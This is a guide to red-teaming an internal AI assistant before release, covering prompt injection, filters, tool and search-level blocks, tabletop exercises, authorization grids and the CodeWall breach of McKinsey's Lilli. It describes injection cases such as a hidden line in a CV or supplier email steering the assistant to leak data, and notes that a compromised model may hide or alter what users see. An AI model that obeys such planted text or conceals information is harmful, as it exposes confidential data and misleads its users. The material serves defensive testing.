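# Red-teaming an internal AI assistant before production: testing that a block holds

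## The internal assistant and the kinds of block it relies on

An internal assistant is an AI system that an organisation runs for its own staff. It answers questions using the organisation's documents and email, and often it can also act through tools, for example by sending an email or changing a record in a database. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial example. Much of what such an assistant can reach is confidential, and some of its actions are hard to undo, so organisations add blocks, which are measures meant to stop it from disclosing something or taking an action. Before release, security teams can test whether the blocks hold by red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would.

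People often use "red teaming" loosely for related activities. Penetration testers look for exploitable flaws in the conventional parts of a system, such as its servers, logins and network connections. A benchmark evaluation runs a fixed set of inputs through a model and scores the outputs against expected ones. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident with a facilitator, without touching the system. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines red teaming as checking, from an attacker's viewpoint, whether countermeasures work, and adds that standard evaluation tools alone can hardly confirm this. *AI security testing*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends combining red teaming with conventional testing, because the server that connects a model to its tools may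 also have ordinary web flaws.

The worked example from here on is an invented company with 5,000 staff. Its assistant searches documents and mail, and it can send email.

### One question, from sign-in to answer

Suppose a buyer in the purchasing department asks the assistant to find the delivery dates the packaging supplier last confirmed and email them to the warehouse team.

The identity check comes first. The buyer has signed in with a password and a second factor, so every later step can run under the buyer's name and permissions. The request then goes to the orchestrator, the ordinary software that passes material between the other parts. The orchestrator adds the system prompt, which is the developers' standing description of the assistant's job and rules, and queries the document search. The search index covers documents and mail across the company and records who may open each item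 and its sensitivity label. The search returns a few passages, perhaps two emails from the supplier and a page of the contract. Engineers call this step retrieval or grounding.

The large language model runs next. It is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It receives a single text made up of the system prompt, the buyer's question and the retrieved passages. The model cannot send mail itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names the mail tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body. The mail tool, which is conventional software, carries out or rejects the request and returns a result. The orchestrator appends that result to the text, and the model continues with a reply to the buyer. An output filter checks the reply before the buyer reads that the dates are on their way to the warehouse.

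Microsoft describes much the same path for Copilot. The user signs in under the company's multifactor and access policies, Copilot searches mail, chats and documents within that user's permissions, and the model receives the question and the search results. In its description of the related Copilot Chat, Microsoft adds that the orchestrator coordinates safety checks throughout and logs the interaction for audit. Because the search is tied to the user's permissions, the assistant has no privileged access of its own, but it can turn up anything the user could technically open, including a folder that somebody shared too widely years ago and that no colleague would have found by chance.

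### Prompt injection

Two of the passages in the buyer's request were emails from the supplier, which is outside the company. The model received them in the same text as the developers' rules. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this mixing of sources.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and types the text. For example, an employee might use clever phrasing to try to make the assistant quote a colleague's appraisal. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will process later, and the user is often the victim. A supplier could hide an instruction in an email, which the model would read when the buyer asked an innocent question. *Prompt injection is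 not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an assistant to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it.

The title of that post refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. NIST likens prompt injection to this attack because data and instructions share a channel in both. David C accepts the comparison but thinks it misleads people about the remedy. A database distinguishes commands from values, so programmers can prevent the attack by sending the two separately. A language model makes no such distinction; it only predicts the next token. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never go away as the database attack largely has, and prefers to treat the model as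 an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. On this view, a team should plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

Developers label each part of the text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these sources different authority. To study how models represent these labels internally, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different labels. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When text sounded like a user's request but was labelled as tool output, the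 probes still classified it mostly as user text. Such confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

Better training might shrink that confusion. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether training could ever remove it, and their answer is no. Imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether its source was trusted or untrusted, both being equally likely. The best possible observer errs with probability

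P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It runs from 0, when they are distributed identically, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the best observer still errs once in a hundred cases. Untrusted text also enters the same computation that produces refusals and tool calls, and training covers only finitely many of the endless ways to encode one meaning. From these pieces the three derive that no mechanism working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that control decisions depend on what a text means and never on how someone has encoded it.

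One weakness of the result is that Pant and colleagues assume that instructions and data overlap in the model's deeper, context-dependent states. For single tokens, the overlap follows directly because instructions and data use the same words. The theorem also does not cover how often failures occur, and the rate could be low even if a guarantee is impossible. For a company, it matters more that the theorem does not apply to some designs, including any system in which software outside the model authorises the tool calls.

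A model can also be built to use separate streams instead of one. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with two small open models, of about 4 and 7 billion parameters, each trained once in the usual way and once with the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own response in separate streams. Neither version had any security training. On nearly every injection benchmark, the separated version had a lower attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden outcome). Some attacks still succeeded, though, and a company that buys its model from a vendor cannot choose the architecture.

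Prompt injection comes first for the third year running in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks for applications built on language models. By raw incident counts it would not make the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the figures would also fit a threat that practitioners overrate. In OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the ranking, urges developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. This advice holds up even if the threat is overrated, since following it would do little harm.

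### Six kinds of block

The enforcement point is the component that makes a block effective, and blocks differ mainly in where it is located. Microsoft (2025) divides its own defences against indirect injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A deterministic block follows a fixed rule, so it always makes the same decision on the same input. A probabilistic block only tends to hold, so testers need a different kind of proof for it.

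| Enforcement point | What reaches it | What it decides on | Same input, same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (refusal) | The whole text: system prompt, question, passages, tool results | Learned behaviour, steered by the system prompt | No |
| Input or output filter | The question, a retrieved passage or the draft answer | A pattern match or a classifier's score | Usually, while the version and threshold stay fixed |
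| Document search | The user's identity, and each item's permissions and label | An access rule | Yes, while permissions and labels stay fixed |
| A tool | The tool call and its parameters | A fixed check, such as a list of allowed values | Yes |
| The network | The destination of a connection | A list of permitted destinations | Yes |
| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen shows | A person's judgement | No |

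Refusal by the model is the most flexible of these blocks. Because the model takes in the whole conversation, it can decline a request that no rule-writer foresaw, but it is also exposed to every injected sentence. Most assistants also pick each token partly at random, so a question refused today may be answered tomorrow. Writing the rule into the system prompt does not fix either problem. OWASP's testing guidance states that controls existing only in a system prompt "are not enforced against injection". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

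Filters check the model's input and output. Some match patterns, such as the format of a credit card number, and others are classifiers, models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. Microsoft runs classifiers at several layers of Copilot to detect injected instructions. A filter that lets a sentence through once will let it through every time, so an attacker needs only one wording that works. David C warns in particular against lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly.

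NIST notes that filter models are themselves open to attack and may fail together with the model they monitor. Suppose the model and the filter each miss one attack in a hundred. If their failures were independent, one attack in ten thousand would pass both, but in the worst case they miss the same attacks and the filter adds almost nothing.

A check at document search compares the user with an access list or a label, so the wording of the question does not affect the outcome. Microsoft's data loss prevention product, Purview, offers such a rule for Copilot. An administrator picks a sensitivity label, and Copilot then leaves the content of files and emails with that label out of its answers, though a labelled item may still appear among the citations. The rule covers stored files in only two of Microsoft's storage services and emails sent since the start of 2025, and it does not cover calendar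 invitations. A change to the policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rule also depends on accurate labelling because it never examines what a document contains, so it does not block an unlabelled copy of a secret file.

The check also needs to happen before retrieved text reaches the model. OWASP considers a search component to have failed when it returns forbidden passages, even if the model then doesn't use them, because the data has already crossed the boundary.

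Limits inside a tool apply the same idea to actions. The tool accepts only certain values, or checks whether the user is allowed to take the action, whatever text led to the call. Red Hat, which sells software in this area, describes a design in which the model can propose an action but only the surrounding software can authorise it. The software can then refuse a forbidden action even if the model has been tricked into requesting it repeatedly.

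A network restriction is cruder, and partly for that reason useful. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional setting for users at higher risk. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that this mode limits browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network, and disables some features for which OpenAI cannot give strong deterministic guarantees. Users therefore lose access to the live web. A network rule also doesn't check what passes through a permitted destination. If the assistant may connect to the company's mail server, the rule allows messages to competitors as well as colleagues.

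The last kind of block is human approval, in which the software holds an action until a person confirms it. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry from an older edition of its ranking, already advised requiring the user's approval before an application sends or deletes email. Microsoft calls such confirmation the last line of defence. The hold is deterministic, but the confirmation depends on the person, how many requests they have clicked through that morning, and what the screen shows. *LLM01* also points out that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. An approval screen that shows the model's summary of an email is therefore a weaker block than one that shows the actual recipient and text.

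### The three blocks of the example company

The invented company relies on three blocks, each at a different enforcement point.

**Block A** keeps documents labelled Restricted out of answers to staff outside the human resources department (HR). The document search enforces it. When the buyer from purchasing asks a question, the search removes every Restricted passage before the model receives anything. If the search works as designed, no phrasing of the question can get a Restricted passage to the model. The block depends on the document labels and the list of HR staff, both of which people maintain by hand.

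**Block B** prevents the assistant from sending email to outside addresses. The mail tool enforces it by comparing each recipient's address with the company's domains and rejecting the call if any address falls outside them. The company could not have placed this block in the network, because internal and external messages leave the assistant by the same connection to the mail server.

**Block C** is an output filter, a classifier that stops answers containing salary figures. It is needed because Block A misses salaries in places that nobody thought to label, such as an old budget spreadsheet or an offer letter forwarded to a line manager. Checking the answer regardless of where the figures came from lets the classifier cover those cases, but also makes its task vaguer than that of the other two blocks. It is clear whether an address belongs to a company domain, but the company has to decide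 whether a pay band, a percentage raise or a contractor's day rate counts as a salary figure. The buyer will also complain if the classifier starts to withhold the supplier's prices.

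## Tabletop exercises: working through a failure on paper

Before anyone attacks the three blocks, the example company can hold a tabletop exercise to find out what its staff would do if a block failed. The discussion takes a few hours and can reveal faults that no attack on the software would, such as a tool that nobody is responsible for.

### How a tabletop runs

Tabletop exercises are older than AI assistants. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) described them for NIST, with examples that include power failures and a fire. Participants start from a written plan, such as one for responding to security incidents, and use the discussion to check whether the plan would work and whether everyone with a role in it knows that role.

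A small design team chooses the topic and objectives and invites the participants. Senior managers and operational staff start in separate sessions, because managers need questions about decisions and oversight, while operational staff need questions about procedures. A later joint session tests whether the two groups can work together. Managers' sessions usually last two to four hours and operational ones up to eight. Even a simple exercise takes about a month to plan.

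The facilitator leads the discussion, and a note-taker, whom Grance and colleagues call the data collector, writes down what the players say and decide. Both need to know the plan thoroughly. The design team sets the evaluation criteria beforehand so the note-taker knows what to listen for. At the example company, one criterion might be that the players can name, within five minutes, the person authorized to suspend the assistant.

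The guide recommends a short scenario, because players tend to spend the session picking a long one apart. It also recommends seating teammates separately, so that they think for themselves and hear how other departments work. The facilitator tells the story, asks an opening question and then mostly lets the players talk, adding questions when the discussion slows down or misses an objective.

The players hold a debrief right after the exercise to discuss what they did well, where they need training and what is wrong with the plan. The facilitator's and note-taker's observations go into a report with recommendations, and the person in charge of the plan can then assign each action to a named person.

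Many exercises release the story in stages, through scenario updates that planners call "injects". In the NIST guide, scripted updates are part of larger exercises, and each one specifies when it arrives, who receives it, who supposedly sent it and by what channel. In one example, the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. Tabletop designers now use updates too. The updates make players decide before they know how the story ends, as they would have to in a real incident.

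### Discussing, rehearsing and testing

Grance and colleagues distinguish the tabletop from functional exercises and tests, which people often confuse with it. In a functional exercise, which can take several days, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. The guide uses the word "test" only for measuring whether systems and their components work, in conditions as close as possible to normal operation.

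Suppose a company's plan includes a call tree, in which each person who hears of an emergency phones the next few. In a tabletop exercise, the players say whom they would phone. In a functional exercise, they make the calls. In a test, someone measures whether the calls reach everyone within the time limit.

The US emergency management agency's *Exercise Descriptions* also describes a smaller activity, the drill, which usually checks one specific function in one organisation. For example, one person could switch off the assistant's access to mail while a colleague times how long it takes.

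Even the guide's "test" differs considerably from red teaming. It checks whether equipment keeps working in bad conditions, such as a power failure, while a red team checks whether somebody can make a system that is working normally do something forbidden. A company could therefore complete every activity in the guide without learning how Block A responds to an attacker.

### Three published designs

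The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran the exercise closest to the example company's situation. On 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in France, it gathered 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, with 50 facilitators and observers (ANSSI, *AI & Cyber*, 2025). The agency thought AI and security experts cooperated too little, so it mixed them in every room. Each room had two facilitators, one specializing in crisis management and the other in AI security.

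One of the two strands was a data leak through an AI office assistant. In the scenario ANSSI gave its facilitators, many companies use a supplier's open-source model for office work such as summarising mail and searching documents. Researchers find and publish a vulnerability in the model. Opportunistic attackers then use prompt injection to extract confidential information from several companies, including a fictional financial firm called Novatrade Capital, and the stolen data later appears online. In the other strand, a state-backed attacker poisons a video surveillance model from the same supplier, causing a false alarm that leads to the evacuation of an airport.

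The players received the story in stages, each with some of the exercise's eleven guiding questions. One set covered how they would trace an attack that had already happened and check what data the system could reach. Another covered what their organisation would do first.

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* records the participants' answers. To trace an attack, they wanted logs of the model's activity and of the data going in and out. To limit the system's reach, they wanted strict, auditable access controls and a way to isolate a single affected component. The first step they most often proposed was to disconnect the compromised system from the internet but leave it switched on to preserve evidence. They would also start an investigation, activate a crisis checklist prepared in advance and make any notifications the law requires.

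A company that rents its assistant from a cloud provider has no machine to disconnect, so it has to adapt that first step. The nearest equivalent is to disable the connectors, which link the assistant to mail, documents and other systems, and to preserve the logs. The answers also mostly describe what organisations ought to have. ANSSI doesn't report how many of those present could have produced a list of what their assistant had retrieved, which would have been more informative.

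ANSSI recommends deploying a limited version of an AI system for security testing before any wide release, so that a team can find and fix flaws while few people depend on the system. It also recommends including the teams that work on AI in crisis plans and preparing manual substitutes for critical processes. ANSSI presents this advice as a synthesis of the discussions that binds neither the participants nor the organisers, so it amounts to informed opinion from an unusually large and mixed group.

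The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a tabletop exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a security incident in an AI-enabled system. CISA described it as the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector. A second exercise, hosted by the AI company Scale AI, tested a draft playbook for collaboration on AI security incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. When CISA released the playbook, it reported that about 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises.

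The exercise mainly covered how companies and governments should share information during an incident, so it offers little help to a company trying to work out who is responsible for its mail tool. Its use of a draft is still worth copying, because a tabletop is a good way to test a document while it is easy to change.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries published advice on adopting AI agents carefully. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including training staff to respond, keeping evidence and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They cover incidents in which an agent acts without instructions from its operator or an attacker,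 which would exclude a leak through prompt injection.

*Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, describes a much smaller exercise. It takes 60 minutes and involves three to five people, including the facilitator, who can be anyone in the organisation. The session consists of a ten-minute introduction, ten minutes of initial discussion, thirty minutes of scenario updates and ten minutes to agree on actions. The players first see the scenario on the day. The facilitator opens by explaining that the purpose is to find gaps in systems and processes and that nobody will be blamed. One of the three scenarios concerns a chatbot that gives customers misleading information; the others deal with recruitment and a grant application.

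The guide's best advice is to question vague answers. If a player says "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the company keeps it. The session should end with one to three actions that the organisation could realistically make progress on within a few months.

The National AI Centre also tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works. This keeps non-specialists in the conversation and is probably right for a general session on governance. An exercise about blocks needs that technical discussion, because the players cannot work out who should have prevented a leak without asking whether the document search, the mail tool or the output filter was supposed to stop it.

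### The example company's tabletop: a pay letter outside HR

The example company takes the no-blame rule and the follow-up questions from the Australian design, and the paired facilitators from the French one. It holds the exercise before release, so the story is set in an imagined third week of use. The seven players are the assistant's product owner, the engineer who runs the document search, an administrator from the mail team, the HR manager who maintains the document labels and the list of HR staff, the head of incident response, a lawyer and a member of the service desk. A crisis specialist and a security engineer facilitate, and a colleague takes notes.

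The scenario depends on a canary record, an invented document or message that a company plants with a unique marker so that staff can recognise it if it leaks. This one is a pay-review letter to a fictional employee, labelled Restricted, with a reference number that appears nowhere else and a proposed raise of 4%. Nobody outside HR should be able to get it from the assistant.

The session lasts two hours. After a 15-minute introduction, the players learn only that the service desk has received a complaint about an odd answer. The facilitators then release an update every 15 minutes.

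| Minute | Scenario update | Question for the players | Gap it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A buyer in purchasing asked about training budgets. The answer mentioned a 4% raise and quoted the reference number of a pay letter. The buyer has sent in a screenshot. | Who recognises the number as a canary, and who declares an incident? | The service desk has no list of canaries, or nobody knows who may declare an incident. |
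| 30 | The head of incident response asks where the assistant found the letter. | Which passages did the document search return for this question? | The company logs questions and answers but has no log of retrieved documents. |
| 45 | The search engineer finds two copies. The original has its label. The other is in a shared folder, where HR exported it without a label along with 60 real pay letters. | Did Block A fail? Who looks for other unlabelled copies? | Nobody is responsible for labels on exported files. |
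| 60 | The buyer also had the assistant email the answer to a project mailing list. A contractor on the list, who uses an outside address, has replied to ask what the pay letter is about. | Did Block B fail? Who can find out what the mail tool checked? | The mail tool has no owner. The assistant team thought the mail team ran it, and the mail team runs only the server. |
| 75 | The head of HR wants all sending stopped immediately. Purchasing needs the document search for a tender that closes today. | Can the company switch off sending alone? Who gives the order, and who decides when sending may resume? | There is no way to switch off one connector without shutting down the whole assistant. |

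The unlabelled copy and the mailing list are meant to start an argument among the players. Block A did what its designers intended, since it removes passages labelled Restricted and this copy had no label. So did Block B, because the mailing list has an address in the company's own domain. Block C, the filter for salary figures, let through a percentage, and the company has never decided whether a percentage raise counts as a salary figure. A detail from a pay letter has therefore left the company although all three blocks arguably worked. The players will probably disagree about whether to call that a failure, because they already have different ideas of what the blocks are supposed to do.

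Gaps can also combine. Disclosing the canary harms nobody, but the same folder holds the 60 real letters, and the lawyer needs to know whether the assistant has shown any of them to staff outside HR. Without a log of retrieved documents, nobody can tell, so the lawyer must decide whether to inform 60 employees about a disclosure that may never have happened.

How much a tabletop exercise reveals depends heavily on the facilitators. When the mail administrator says "we'd see that in the logs", they ask which log, who can open it and how far back it goes. When a player objects that the mail tool would never have let the message out, the note-taker adds the objection to a list of things to test, and the facilitators continue the scenario without arguing.

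The last half-hour goes to the debrief and the actions. At the example company, the list might look like this:

| Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Log which passages the document search returns for each question | Search engineer | Before adversarial testing |
| Appoint an owner for the mail tool | Product owner | One week |
| Build a switch that stops sending but leaves search running, and time its use in a drill | The new owner of the mail tool | Before release |
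| Give the service desk a way to check for canary reference numbers | Head of incident response | One week |
| Decide whether a percentage raise counts as a salary figure | HR manager | Before testing of Block C |
| Write down who may suspend the assistant and who may restart it | Head of incident response | Two weeks |

Six actions is twice the Australian maximum. A company that doubts it will finish them all should start with the log and an owner for the mail tool. The investigation stalled without the log, and nobody can take responsibility for the switch until the tool has an owner.

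The security team also leaves with the note-taker's list of things to test:

- whether the document search ever returns a Restricted passage to someone outside HR, including someone who has recently left the department;
- what the assistant reveals from unlabelled copies of Restricted documents;
- whether the assistant can reach an outside address through an internal mailing list or a forwarding rule;
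- which ways of expressing pay get past the output filter.

These are still topics, and the team has to turn each into a sentence that a test could show to be false.

### What a discussion can establish

In the story, the document search held back the labelled letter and returned the unlabelled one because the facilitators wrote it that way. They could also have written that the search returned the labelled letter. The exercise didn't depend on how the real search behaves, so it provides no evidence about whether Block A works.

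A tabletop exercise provides evidence about the organisation, and some of that evidence is stronger than the rest. If the product owner and the mail administrator each thought the other's team looked after the mail tool, the company has almost certainly found a real gap, because they are the people who would know. The administrator's assurance that the tool rejects outside addresses is much weaker evidence. The administrator may be right, but the company already believed this before the exercise and wants to test whether it is true.

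Players can also be wrong about what is missing. The company may keep a log of retrieved documents that nobody in the room has heard of. During an incident, though, a log that the search engineer cannot find within an hour is not much better than no log. An estimate such as "we could switch off sending in ten minutes" is also only an opinion until somebody tests it, which a drill would do in an afternoon.

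It is harder to say whether exercises make organisations respond better to later incidents. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary for the news site CyberScoop, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky report that exercises revealed people and outside contacts missing from their own documented workflow, which could have slowed the response to a real attack. They argue that hands-on exercises show more about readiness than plans, checklists or training records do. Their account is useful testimony from practitioners, but it does not compare teams that held exercises with teams that did not. The article's only example of measured improvement is hypothetical, and it involves an analyst whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% on a technical lab, not a tabletop exercise. ANSSI reports how many people took part and what they recommended, but not how their organisations handled incidents afterwards.

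A convincing study of whether tabletop exercises improve incident response would follow similar organisations, some with exercises and some without, through real incidents. This would be difficult because serious incidents are rare and differ greatly from one another. A tabletop before release can still be useful for finding gaps. If the players discover that nobody owns the mail tool, the company can appoint an owner that week, whether or not the exercise helps them handle a real leak better.

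## Writing the claim, the scope and the test environment

The example company's policy has one sentence about its first block: "The assistant must not reveal HR data." No test could show this to be false, because nobody has settled which data it covers, which users it applies to or what "reveal" means. HR data includes the holiday calendar, which all staff may see, and HR staff need the assistant to find pay letters for them. "Reveal" could mean quoting a letter, summarising it or only confirming that it exists.

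Before testing, the security team rewrites the policy as a block claim, a testable sentence that states who is blocked, what they cannot obtain or do, by which routes, and which component stops them. The team also has to agree which parts of the system the testers may attack and build a safe environment for those attacks.

### The claim for Block A

The team settles on this wording, with the details underneath: "Nobody outside HR can use the assistant to obtain anything from a document labelled Restricted, by any route in the grid, because the document search removes the document before the model receives it."

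| Part of the claim | Block A |
|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone not on the HR list. People who leave HR count from one hour after the list changes. |
| Protected thing | The document's text, its title, and any fact that appears nowhere else |
| Routes | Every row of the grid in the next part |
| Enforcement point | The document search |
| Expected observation | The log of retrieved passages contains nothing from the document, and neither does the answer |
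| Failure | Any text or title from the document in the log or the answer, even if the model doesn't use it |

The title is on the list because exposing it can do as much damage as exposing the document. A buyer who sees a file called "Closure of packaging line, March" learns about the closure without opening it. Microsoft's rule for Copilot lets labelled items appear among the citations, so this claim would fail even when the rule works as Microsoft describes.

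Naming the enforcement point also changes what counts as a pass. Suppose the buyer asks for a colleague's pay letter and the assistant declines. The search may have returned nothing, or it may have returned the letter and the model refused to quote it. In the second case, Block A has failed and only the refusal protected the letter. Testers can tell the two cases apart only from the log of retrieved passages, because they look identical in the chat.

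Writing the claim for Block B exposes a problem before anyone runs a test. The claim "The assistant cannot send a message to anyone outside the company" is false if an internal mailing list has outside members, as one did in the tabletop exercise. The company can make the tool look up a list's members before sending, or it can narrow the claim to messages addressed directly to outsiders and record that it accepts the gap.

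Block C first needs a definition of "salary figure". If the HR manager decides, for example, that a percentage raise counts and a contractor's day rate does not, the team can write down what the filter should stop. Because the filter is a classifier and makes mistakes, the team should also state how often it may miss a salary figure.

### Every route against every role

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* describes an authorization matrix, a table of an application's features against its users' roles, with the expected responses for permitted and forbidden access. The matrix below, for Block A, lists routes to a document instead of features. In it, "text" means the assistant should return the contents of a Restricted document, and "none" means it should return nothing from the document.

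| Route | HR specialist | Buyer | Left HR last week | Line manager | Not signed in | Does the document search act here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the chat | Text | None | None | None | None | Yes |
| The user's mail folders | Text | None | None | Undecided | None | Yes |
| Email attachments | Text | None | None | Undecided | None | Only if the attachment has its own label in the index |
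| Summaries that HR staff have saved | Text | None | None | None | None | Only if the summary has inherited the label |
| Shared link pasted into the chat | Text | None | None | None | None | No, the assistant opens the link directly |
| File open in another app | Text | None | None | Undecided | None | No, the assistant reads the open file |

The HR column matters as much as the others, because without it a search that returned nothing to anyone would score perfectly. In the sample program that accompanies OWASP's matrix, refusing a role that should have access counts as an error, and so does any response that is neither the expected grant nor the expected refusal, such as a timeout.

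Three cells are undecided because a line manager may have received a Restricted letter about someone on their own team. The claim has no exception for this case, though it seems odd for the assistant to withhold a letter the manager can open. The company has to decide before the tests whether to add one. Otherwise, the first time a manager gets a summary, people will disagree about whether the block failed.

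The last column contains the most useful finding, which the team reached without sending any hostile prompts. Block A cannot hold on two of the routes because they don't use the document search. On two others, it works only if the text has kept its label. For each of these four routes, the company could add a check, disable the route, or remove it from the claim and tell the people who rely on the claim.

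Commercial products have similar gaps. Microsoft says its data loss prevention rules cannot scan the contents of files that users upload directly into a Copilot prompt. Microsoft also says Copilot does not recognise labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, or labels on data that arrives through connectors from outside sources. In a 2025 preview of the blocking rule, a labelled attachment got through if the email carrying it had no matching label.

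Such coverage changes over time. Until this year, Microsoft's rule did not block Copilot from using labelled files stored on a laptop's own disk. Asböck (2026), in *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations*, reports that the company was extending the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, with completion expected in June. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to change their policies. A customer's grid from March could therefore be wrong by July even if the customer changed no settings, so each grid needs a date.

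The grid has 30 combinations of route and role, and testing only the chat row leaves the other routes unchecked. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) observes that testers tend to overlook access-control flaws because finding them takes manual effort. If the team cannot get an account for some role, it can report that part of the grid as untested rather than sound, following the practice in AppSec Labs' *Authorization testing*.

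### Why the scope has to extend past the chat window

In March 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, reported that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. Lilli offers chat and document search to more than 43,000 staff. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a login and gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours.

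Lilli was exposed through a database flaw that had little to do with AI. It had more than 200 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests), and 22 of them required no login. One of these was vulnerable to SQL injection, an older database attack that people often compare with prompt injection. By CodeWall's count, the database gave access to 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages that Lilli used for retrieval. It also held Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could write to the database as well as read it, and so could have changed the assistant's instructions for the whole firm without altering any code.

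In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey as saying that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall may therefore have reached a list of file names and not the files. But if CodeWall is right about the retrieval passages, separate storage protected less than "never at risk" suggests, because those passages are also document text.

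The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) finds the flaw credible but the claimed extent poorly supported. CodeWall published no screenshots or sample records, and it did not separate data its agent could have reached from data the agent opened or copied. McKinsey's statement is about what someone accessed, while CodeWall's figures are mostly about what was reachable, so both accounts could be true. The example company can avoid this kind of dispute in its own tests by having testers record reachable, opened and copied data separately.

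The lesson about scope holds despite these doubts. A team could have typed thousands of hostile questions into Lilli's chat window and learned nothing about the 22 open endpoints. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. Price sells a competing service and is the only source for that claim, but such a flaw is easy to miss if nobody has included the endpoints in the test's scope.

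For Block A, the case adds a seventh row to the grid: a direct request to the search service, without the assistant, tried with each account and with none. If the service answers such requests without checking who sent them, Block A protects only people who use the official window. The case also makes it necessary to ask who can change a block's settings. The example company puts these in scope:

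- the chat and every other app in which the assistant runs;
- the orchestrator, the document search and the mail tool, including requests sent straight to them;
- the places that store the system prompt, the HR list, the labels, the list of company domains and the salary filter's threshold;
- the logs, which now hold copies of Restricted passages that the search has returned to HR staff.

The last item is a side effect of the tabletop exercise, because the company added a log afterwards that could also leak the same text.

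Some parts of the system stay out of scope. The company rents its model, so it has no authority to attack the vendor's servers and can test the model only by sending it requests. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide advises teams to sort components into commercial services, open-source software and in-house software, because the category determines whether testers can examine a component from the inside. The company should write down what it excludes and the evidence it relies on instead.

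### When the permission was wrong from the start

A test can turn up a leak even if every block works. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026, Fortune) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Many real employees can open far more than anyone intended, through old group memberships, public links and sites shared with the whole company.

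Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, and the article gives no count. Bargury's explanation is that companies built their permission systems for people, who give up after enough tedious searching, while agents keep searching.

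In the example company, suppose a buyer's question brings up a pay letter. The cause could be any of the following:

- The letter had its label and the buyer was not on the HR list. Block A failed, and the search engineer has to repair it. The error that let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in February 2026, despite rules against it, was a failure of this kind.
- The letter had no label. Block A worked as designed, and the HR manager has to find and label the other copies.
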